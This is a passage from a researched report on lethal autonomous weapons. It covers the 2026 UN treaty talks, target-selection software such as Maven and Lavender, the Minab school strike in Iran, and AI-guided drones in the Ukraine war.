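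According to diplomats cited by InfoCom, Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Egypt's delegation shouted at the president on the last day, after the conference had excluded several non-party states from the negotiations. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States also resisted a commitment to binding rules.

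Under the deal reached shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, the experts' group is to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, so ABC Color's description of the result as formal negotiations is too strong. In 2028 the group will recommend the instrument's legal form, and Anews reports that a binding protocol is one option.

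The new wording goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty remained open. But Russia, the United States or any other party can still block a treaty in 2028 by objecting to the text, its legal form or both.

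### How many governments want a binding treaty?

Support has grown quickly. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Human Rights Watch put the number at 76 in early September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. During the November conference, more than 95 states supported a treaty, according to a Stop Killer Robots count that Anews reported.

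The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. In October 2026, 163 states there voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee's November 2025 resolution had received 156 votes in favour, with 5 against and 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The whole Assembly then adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6. These resolutions do not bind states, and voting to negotiate an instrument does not commit a state to accepting a binding one, which probably explains much of the difference between 163 and about 100.

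Press reports conflict on the positions of France and Germany. Antena 3 lists both, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among states that opposed a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. The same article reports that European and NATO states expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. In their own statements in September, France said that the next mandate could be for negotiating a future instrument, though it recognised that others might disagree, and Germany wanted further work on "a meaningful instrument". Neither said whether the instrument should be legally binding, so both governments seem willing to negotiate but undecided, at least in public, about its legal form.

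Turkey told the experts that their work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. China's position is less clear. *The Guardian* counted it among the states that supported or would consider a protocol, but China, in its September statement, asked only for a mandate that all parties could accept.

### Is new law needed?

Opponents of a treaty start by arguing that the law of war already applies, which nobody disputes. Russia adds, much as the United States has, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. That is not a reason to oppose a rule limited to weapons whose effects nobody can foresee, because there is no reason to expect less harm from such weapons.

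Reuters reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Guidelines can change as technology does. The American delegate also proposed that states exchange information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, to build confidence and inform any later instrument. India wants more time for discussion and suggested comparing how states carry out the agreed elements. It also warned against rules that hinder legitimate research or stigmatise the technology.

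Governments can change guidelines quickly, which is an advantage, but they can weaken them as quickly as they can improve them. Updates can also be slow. The Pentagon, for example, missed the president's 90-day deadline for publicly updating Directive 3000.09. A treaty could deal with changing technology by stating in its main text what users must know and control, and leaving the technical tests to annexes that are easier to amend.

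Singapore's delegate made a better argument, saying that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed out, and that a premature treaty would not be the "gold standard" its supporters want. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have this problem, since Russia, China and the United States have joined neither. Several European states have recently left the mine ban because they fear Russia, and a country bordering Russia could reasonably hesitate to give up a weapon that Russia keeps.

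Verification would also be difficult. A software update can let a drone act without waiting for approval, and an inspector could not see the change from outside. A treaty would therefore have to rely heavily on records, national reviews and reports from the field.

Supporters reply that the existing rules are too general. The law requires feasible precautions but does not specify how long a munition may search, how much its user must know about the seeker, or whether a machine may select people as targets, so each government decides for itself. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law, and the six positions in the table support that concern. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would create common obligations and standards.

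The case for new law is strongest on those open questions. Repeating that attacks must be proportionate would achieve little. A ban on target profiles that represent people would settle a question that present law leaves in dispute, as would a duty to tell commanders a weapon's tested error rate. Such rules could be useful even without the major powers, because the states that joined would write them into their procurement and training and could refuse to buy weapons that did not comply. But the rules would not protect anyone from the weapons of states that stayed out, such as Russia.

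### Ways around the veto

A protocol to the CCW binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let others negotiate one and decline to join. Instead, it withholds consensus, which prevents willing states from making rules for themselves in this forum. Procedure can also stop work there. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

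Panama's delegate suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of parties can have a conference called on a new protocol. The 70 parties that wanted negotiations in September would be enough. But under the same article, states adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus in 1980. The majority could probably convene the conference and still face the same objection at the end.

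States could adopt a treaty through the General Assembly, where none of them has a veto. They did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. The Assembly adopted the text a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Willing governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as some did on cluster munitions. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, told Reuters that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if states failed to agree within the convention.

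South Africa, South Korea and India all warned against splitting the work between forums. The CCW has the advantage that Russia, China, the United States and Israel are parties to it. The two-year mandate gives supporters of a treaty a reason to wait, but waiting also means two more years without new restrictions, which suits opponents. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told *The Guardian* that governments could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

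## How is target-selection software used in war?

Software that proposes targets but leaves the decision to an officer falls outside the UN experts' description of autonomous weapons and mostly outside Directive 3000.09. Israel has used such software in Gaza, and the United States has used it in Iran. In both wars, the argument is about how much the approving officers decided.

### From sensor data to a strike

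Target-selection software first gathers data, such as drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted phone signals and old intelligence records. It then matches entries that seem to concern the same person or place, a step engineers call data fusion. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, also takes in reports that civilians send through a chatbot and readings from acoustic sensors, according to CSIS.

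Next, the software scores what it has found. For objects, engineers train a program on thousands of labelled images, and it gives each new shape a label and a confidence score, such as "rocket launcher, 0.87". For people, they give the program records of known fighters, and it scores others by how similar their phone contacts, movements and habits are. Both scores measure resemblance to the training examples, so a man who keeps changing his phone may score highly whether he is a fighter or a phone repairer.

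Somebody has to choose the score at which a name goes on the target list, and that choice helps to determine who dies. Suppose a cut-off of 90 out of 100 yields 5,000 names, of which 1 in 20 is wrong, and a cut-off of 70 yields 20,000 names, of which 1 in 5 is wrong. Lowering the cut-off makes the list four times as long but multiplies the number of wrongly listed people by sixteen, from 250 to 4,000.

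The software can then rank the candidate targets by the commander's priorities and by how soon each is likely to move. It can also propose a weapon by comparing the range, fuel and munitions of the available aircraft with the damage the commander wants to do. Before an officer approves the attack, staff are supposed to check each candidate against the evidence and a list of protected sites such as hospitals and schools.

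Some targets reach the list because a sensor has just detected them, and the main danger is that the program has misread the image. Others come from a database entry that an analyst made years ago. The main danger then is that the record is out of date, and no program may have examined the building. Data fusion can make an old record look more reliable than it is, because software that compares three databases will find three sources in agreement even if all three copied the same entry.

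### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage because its analysts had far more video than they could watch. Palantir Technologies, an American data company, makes the current product, the Maven Smart System. The system combines more than 150 data inputs and supports operations from targeting to command and control, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times.

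In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget and plans. CSIS reports that this effectively made Maven the backbone of the department's project to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. CSIS doubts that Maven suits this role, because its makers built it to give users a shared picture of intelligence, not to plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones. The services are also building their own systems on top of Maven or alongside it.

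Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven's object recognition correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow, while soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do so 84 per cent of the time. Those figures are old for software of this kind, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published newer ones.

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, including the network of software agents mentioned earlier. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, promised that the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reports. Agents could carry out several of the steps described above in sequence, so an officer might see only the result. The announcement concerned future tools, so it does not show what American forces had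 used in Iran four months earlier.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an article by Yuval Abraham about an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and that in the first weeks it marked as many as 37,000 people. A second system, Gospel, marked buildings.

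According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. About two weeks into the war, the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists of junior militants without examining the data behind each name. Staff then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. The army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. The true error rate could also be higher than the sample showed. One source said that the training examples included civil defence workers, so a check that used the same loose definition of a militant would have counted some civilians as correctly marked.

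The officers also said the army preferred to bomb junior militants at home, often with unguided bombs, and accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each militant. These were human decisions, and under them even a perfectly accurate target list would have led to the deaths of many families.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It also said its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and in military orders. If the officers' account is accurate, staff either ignored that requirement or followed it only in form, because confirming that a target is male does not verify that he is a fighter.

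Later evidence has weakened part of the denial. *The Guardian* reported that same month on a recorded 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a program that started from known militants and ranked other people by their similarity to them. He said the unit had used it in Gaza in 2021, and stressed that people made the decisions. The lecture shows that the military had used machine learning to look for militants, but it does not show how Lavender worked in 2023.

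*The New York Times* interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed that day but said its methods remained lawful. This supports what Abraham's sources said about the civilian deaths the military accepted.

The evidence for Gospel's existence is better, because the military described the system on its own website in November 2023. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that year that an AI-driven system produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year in the past. But the 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the 10 per cent error rate come from anonymous officers who spoke to one journalist. Their accounts are serious evidence because they are detailed and consistent,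 but confirming them would require the system's logs, which Israel has not published.

### The first day of the war with Iran

The assault on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is about one every minute and a half. This pace does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since planners can prepare a list weeks in advance.

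People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that in past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and check how each one served the aims of the operation. They said Maven cut much of that work to several minutes before the attack on Iran. None of them said how many of the 1,000 targets the software had proposed, or how many strikes would have been possible without it.

Other accounts add little. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, writes that recent reporting shows AI speeding up target production, but its footnote cites works from 2014 and 2016. It cites a podcast from the third day of the war for its claim that staff could not have sustained the pace without AI. That claim may well be right, but the evidence for it is mostly inference. ARI also repeats press reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude.

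The Pentagon's stated rule is that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part in the targeting process. Nobody has reported an American strike on Iran without human approval, but anonymous officials described people working under an order that left too little time to finalise the targets. Forces can follow the rule even under such an order, because the rule does not specify how long anyone must spend reviewing a target.

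### The school at Minab

One of the targets that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of it.

There is no final death toll. Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and first responders and put it at no fewer than 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* attributes a figure of 168 to Iranian state media. In March, an Iranian-American journalist objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*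 that every figure came from the Iranian regime. Drop Site's interviews are partial evidence against her claim, but the United States has not confirmed any number.

The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is strong. Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that two US officials had told Reuters within days that this was likely. They also noted that American forces were attacking targets in the south while Israel struck in the west. Amnesty International USA used video, satellite images and photographs of the remnants to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Israel does not have. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. The US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he did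 not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, which had conducted the attack. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months.

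In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee the report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also calls for its release. No report had appeared in public sources by early December 2026, so the public knows of the official findings only through anonymous officials.

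### Old data, human checks or AI?

Those officials told Bloomberg that no single decision caused the disaster, and described a series of missed chances to prevent it. The table lists what they said about each possible cause.

| Possible cause | What officials described | Evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | The targeting record still classed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Anonymous officials, supported by commercial satellite images | Why nobody corrected the record |
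| Missed human checks | An analyst's notes on the changes, from as early as 2019, sat in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Anonymous officials | Who approved the target, and what they saw |
| Over-reliance on software | Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information | Anonymous officials | Why they expected this, and whether they skipped a check because of it |
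| An error by the AI itself | Nothing | None public | Whether the software did anything to move the site up the list |

Old data is the best-supported explanation because outsiders can check it. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

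No public evidence shows that AI chose the school or misread an image of it. The site was already labelled as a military facility when it went into Maven, and it was later among the targets recommended for the first day. The officials did not say whether a program or a person recommended it. They criticised people for relying too much on the software, which can happen even when the software works as designed.

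Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but the public evidence does not contradict it. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, though users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition makes it more doubtful that the earlier version did what some staff expected, and suggests that the Pentagon could have asked for such a check sooner.

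Fewer people were available to check targets by hand because Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 staff. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory. Officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

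Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites CNN as reporting that senior officers bypassed database warnings that the target intelligence was outdated. If that is right, commanders would bear more of the blame. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet repeating another organisation's work, so the claim is a lead for investigators rather than an established fact.

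In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and had acted recklessly while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. It also said that American forces were relying on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. The Pentagon officials instead cited an outdated classification of the site. Both accounts could be true, but they imply different failures, because a commander's reported location has to be checked on the day of the strike, while a building's use can be checked months ahead.

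"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the findings are not binding. The White House and the State Department rejected them. But the officials' account, if accurate, supports the mission's findings on verification. An analyst working for the American government knew about the changes years before the strike, much as the ministry in the ambulance case knew about the rain trials. Even without the analyst's notes, planners could have looked at recent images.

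### Do such tools spare civilians?

Governments argue that this software makes attacks more precise. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting manual says AI can corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms, close gaps in intelligence and improve the quality of targeting data. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent mistakes like the one at Minab, for example by automatically checking each target against public sources such as Google Maps. The Israeli military has said that its target-producing unit enables precise attacks with minimal harm to uninvolved people.

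The experts' idea is a good one because a program can compare every entry in a database with current maps and images, which no staff could do for thousands of targets. Finding one school website would have been enough to raise a question about the site at Minab.

"Precise" can mean that a missile lands where the crew aimed it, or that the crew aimed at a lawful target. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles were precise in the first sense, but the targeting still failed. Software that proposes targets can help mainly with the second kind of precision, and neither kind protects the neighbours when the army chooses to bomb a man at home.

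Speed can also outweigh a gain in accuracy. Suppose software cuts the average number of civilians killed per strike from two to one, but lets an army carry out 300 strikes a week instead of 100. Civilian deaths would rise from 200 to 300 a week. Total deaths over the war might still fall if the extra strikes ended it sooner, but a government would have to show that they did.

The available data cannot establish whether Project Maven improves accuracy. ARI criticises how fast the Pentagon is adopting AI, but it calls Maven the clearest example of automation that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' errors. It gives no measurement to support this, and the study it cites in that passage dates from 2016, the year before Maven began.

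In August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972* and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters in Gaza as dead or probably dead by that May. The Gaza health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up roughly 17 per cent of the total. The Israeli military disputed the figures, and the comparison leaves out any fighters the database did not name. It is evidence against the claim of minimal harm, but it cannot isolate the effect of the software, because the army loosened its limits on civilian deaths in the same period.

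A proper test would compare targets that software proposed with similar targets that analysts proposed without it. For each target, the military would need to record the score, the time staff spent on it, whether they rejected it, what they expected to find there, how many civilian deaths they predicted and how many occurred. Investigators independent of the force that carried out the strike would have to check the number of deaths that occurred.

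The Pentagon could test the software without risking lives by running it on old target lists that contain known errors, including the one at Minab. It could then count how many of the errors the software flagged and how many sound targets it flagged by mistake. A person familiar with Palantir's new function told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but it is hard to judge how well the function works without knowing how many it missed.

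Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress that the command is working to improve its protection of civilians, and it hosted a symposium on the subject in October. Hegseth cut the teams of the specialists best placed to collect such data.

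## How far do armed drones already act without an operator?

In Gaza and Iran, people still approved the strikes, even if they reviewed them only briefly. In Ukraine, the Russian and Ukrainian armies are testing drones that seem to choose their own targets without anyone monitoring them.

Jamming is the main reason for building armed drones that can act without an operator. A small attack drone normally sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio, and uses satellite signals to find its position. An enemy can jam all three. In *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, Shekhovtsov identifies the jamming of signals between operator and drone as a main force behind new drone technology on both sides. One solution is to connect the drone to its operator with a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, but the cable limits range and can snag. The other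 is to give the drone software that lets it complete an attack without the operator.

Links can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy and used by Ukraine, communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break the connection. The picture may therefore cut out in the last seconds, when the pilot most needs it.

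Neither army publishes hit rates, but Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her figures do not come from a published trial, but even a smaller gain would be tempting to an army. On average, a unit uses nearly seven drones for each hit at a 15 per cent hit rate and about 1.3 at 75 per cent.

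### From navigation to attack

Navigation is the easiest function to automate. The drone locates itself by comparing its camera images with stored satellite maps, and Zhluktenko says some Ukrainian systems can fly a route this way without human help. A person still chooses the destination, but the drone may not reach it. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert says an error during a 200 km flight could make a drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

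With lock-on, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software then tracks it and steers the drone towards it, even if the link to the pilot fails. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module, the TFL-1, that gives a drone this ability. Because a person has selected the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American definition. But once the link is gone, the pilot cannot call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. Some software can also find a target again after losing sight of it, but it may pick up a different vehicle by mistake.

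Automatic recognition software searches the picture on its own and marks objects that resemble its training examples. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that such a program does not understand a situation the way an operator does. As long as a pilot chooses among the marked objects, the program only proposes targets.

In the final step, the drone no longer waits for an operator before attacking an object it has marked. A drone that can recognise lorries and lock on to one that a pilot has chosen already has most of what it needs to attack a lorry without a pilot choosing it.

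CSIS reports that navigation aids and automatic recognition are already routine in Ukraine, and Zhluktenko says many Ukrainian drones have target lock. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of drones a month, but these totals do not show how many drones have each function. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, finds no reliable count of autonomous drones.

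Drones that select and attack targets without an operator still appear to be at the testing stage. Censor.net reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine had spent recent months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. He said it had attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. His account seems to conflict with Ukrainian officials' assurances that a person decides on strikes. His claim about civilians also needs support, because a drone without a communications link sends back no video. Ukraine would have needed other aircraft, satellites or people on the ground to learn what each drone had hit.

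### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case in which a drone may have chosen its own target is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Molniya drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided it.

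According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, but they did find an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI programs and costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, and they say it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. They believe operators sent the drone to the petrol station and its software then looked for propane tanks.

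This evidence is better than the evidence for most claims of autonomy, but nearly all of it comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer in their photographs was its product. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Bondar told the newspaper that, if confirmed, this would be the first documented case of such a Russian system killing civilians, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Many outlets then ran the story, and Ruberry's (2026) headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, stated the conclusion as fact. These reports repeat one investigation and do not independently confirm it.

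Even if every finding is correct, "fully autonomous" may be the wrong description. If the operators were targeting that particular petrol station, they selected the target and the software only chose which part to hit. Under the American directive, the drone would then look much like a semi-autonomous weapon. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it came across in the area, it selected the target itself. The published accounts do not show which of these is true, though the code might.

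The distinction matters less for the legality of this attack. A petrol station in a city is a civilian object unless it is contributing to military action, and people decided to send the drone there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building on its way to the target. The software may be the reason the drone exploded where it did, but Russian commanders would still have to explain why they chose a petrol station.

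### The V2U, and two statements from CSIS

Russia's V2U is the drone analysts most often cite as fully autonomous. Ukrainian military intelligence says it navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain and selects targets using a Jetson Orin computer, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. McAuliffe reports that later versions have no communications equipment. Without a radio, a drone cannot have a pilot during its attack, but this doesn't prove that it chooses its own target. A cruise missile may also have no pilot, and it flies to coordinates that somebody entered before launch. To show that the V2U chooses its targets, investigators would need to know what its software was looking for and what instructions it had.

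CSIS says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the drone, but also that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements seem to contradict each other, and CSIS does not explain how they fit together, but they can both be true under different definitions of autonomy.

The first statement depends on a demanding definition, such as the one from CSIS, in which a person gives the drone a goal and the drone plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, finds and identifies the target and decides how to strike it. A V2U does not meet this definition if a person has planned its route and specified the kind of object it looks for. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reports that Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, has also said that Russia's technology is not fully autonomous at every stage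 of an operation.

The second statement requires only that the weapon meet the American directive's definition, which is that it can select and engage targets by itself. The V2U meets that definition if the Ukrainian account is right. The decades-old Harpy, which attacks radars, also meets it, so weapons of this kind are not new. But a cheap camera and computer can now look for lorries or people, which are much easier to confuse with civilian objects than a radar signal is.

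The directive's definition is more useful for questions of responsibility, because a drone can kill the wrong person without planning its own route.

### Libya, 2020

An earlier claim of this kind remains uncertain. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces of Libya's Tripoli government had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" the year before, while pursuing the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries a warhead, as an example. It said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

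The panel did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, and it published no logs showing that one had picked a target by itself. Some news reports nevertheless presented the incident as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed people, a claim the panel had not made. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in saying so, as it had earlier in advertising the drone's autonomous capabilities to buyers. No public evidence has settled the matter since.

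### Why outsiders can seldom tell

On many drones, a software setting determines whether a pilot must approve an attack. The airframe, camera and warhead are the same either way, and a witness on the ground sees the same dive.

Accounts of the Hornet drone differ on how autonomous it is. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, as saying that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". That sounds like an autonomous weapon. Zhluktenko describes the same drone as linked to an operator and able to finish an attack if the link fails, which sounds semi-autonomous. Both could be right if units use the drone in different ways, or if the software finds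 the targets and an operator confirms them.

Words such as "operator" also do not show how much a drone does on its own. The expert who told UNN that operators would not soon disappear also described an operator guiding a drone to an area, after which it could lose contact and search for its target independently. Apart from the lost contact, the munition that hit the ambulance worked in much the same way, and the directive would classify that munition as autonomous.

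An investigator has to combine several kinds of evidence, most of which leave the main question open.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | No pilot was steering at the end | Whether somebody fixed the target before launch |
| An AI computer in the wreckage | The drone could run recognition software | Whether the software chose targets or only navigated |
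| Types of object listed in the code | What the software could look for | Whether that function was on during this flight |
| Mission file and flight log | Which mode was on, what the software marked and whether anyone confirmed it | Little, if the records are complete and genuine |

Outsiders almost never get the records in the last row. The explosion may destroy the drone's copy, and the army that launched it can keep any other copy secret. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the computer's memory because nobody had encrypted it, a mistake that Russia can easily correct. The people who recover a drone are usually its targets, and they have reason to portray the enemy's weapons as reckless.

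An army that wanted to prove what its drones had done could keep the mission file and software version at the launch site, where they would survive the strike. These records would show whether anybody had chosen a particular target, even if the drone's own record of what it saw was lost.

### The American build-up

The United States is now spending heavily to catch up. In late 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, with a budget of $225 million, to succeed a drone programme called Replicator. CSIS reports that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group for 2027, about 240 times the group's initial budget.

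In the summer of 2026 Hegseth put the group under a new manager for unmanned systems. The founding memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, makes this official the "single joint integrator" of all unmanned and autonomous programmes, reporting to the deputy secretary. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) In September Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. He gave the preparatory work, Project Agincourt, to Owen West, who ran the Pentagon's unit for buying commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

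West and Strasiser set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command in a one-page memo dated 30 November. Vincent (2026) made the memo public on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The project was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December and discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of the month. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October.

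Sources differ on how much of this needs a new law. Vincent writes that a statute must authorise a new combatant command. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. If Congress refuses to legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

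The plans describe in detail who approves spending. The manager for unmanned systems recommends how to divide money among the forces, and the services make most of the purchases. The published accounts do not cover whether a person must approve a drone's target, or who decides when a unit may waive that requirement. For now, Directive 3000.09 and commanders' orders govern those questions.

In these documents, officials are mostly accountable for progress. West and Strasiser report to Hegseth, and the manager reports to senior leaders on how quickly the forces are adopting the systems. The documents do not identify anyone who would be held accountable if a drone being tested killed civilians. Existing law still applies to the commander who uses the drone, but that commander may have had little say over its software.

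Responsibility for testing is clearer. According to the National Law Review, the manager's office is responsible for tests during development, and a joint task force on autonomous warfare is responsible for tests in operational conditions. The first arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the office's job is to get more autonomous systems into service. The Senate's draft defence bill would give a similar proposed command its own authority over operational tests, which could create the same conflict at that stage.

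Hegseth also wants to test systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October in which West and Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine "which systems scale, and which are cut". The letter gave no start date for operational testing. Combat can reveal weaknesses that an exercise misses, such as vulnerability to a new kind of jamming. But an autonomous weapon that needs senior review under the directive would still have to pass that review before being tested in combat.

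Mistakes are also harder to measure in combat than on a test range, where engineers know what every vehicle is and can count how many wrong ones the drone attacked. In war, they may know only that the drone hit a vehicle, and they may not know even that if it had no link.

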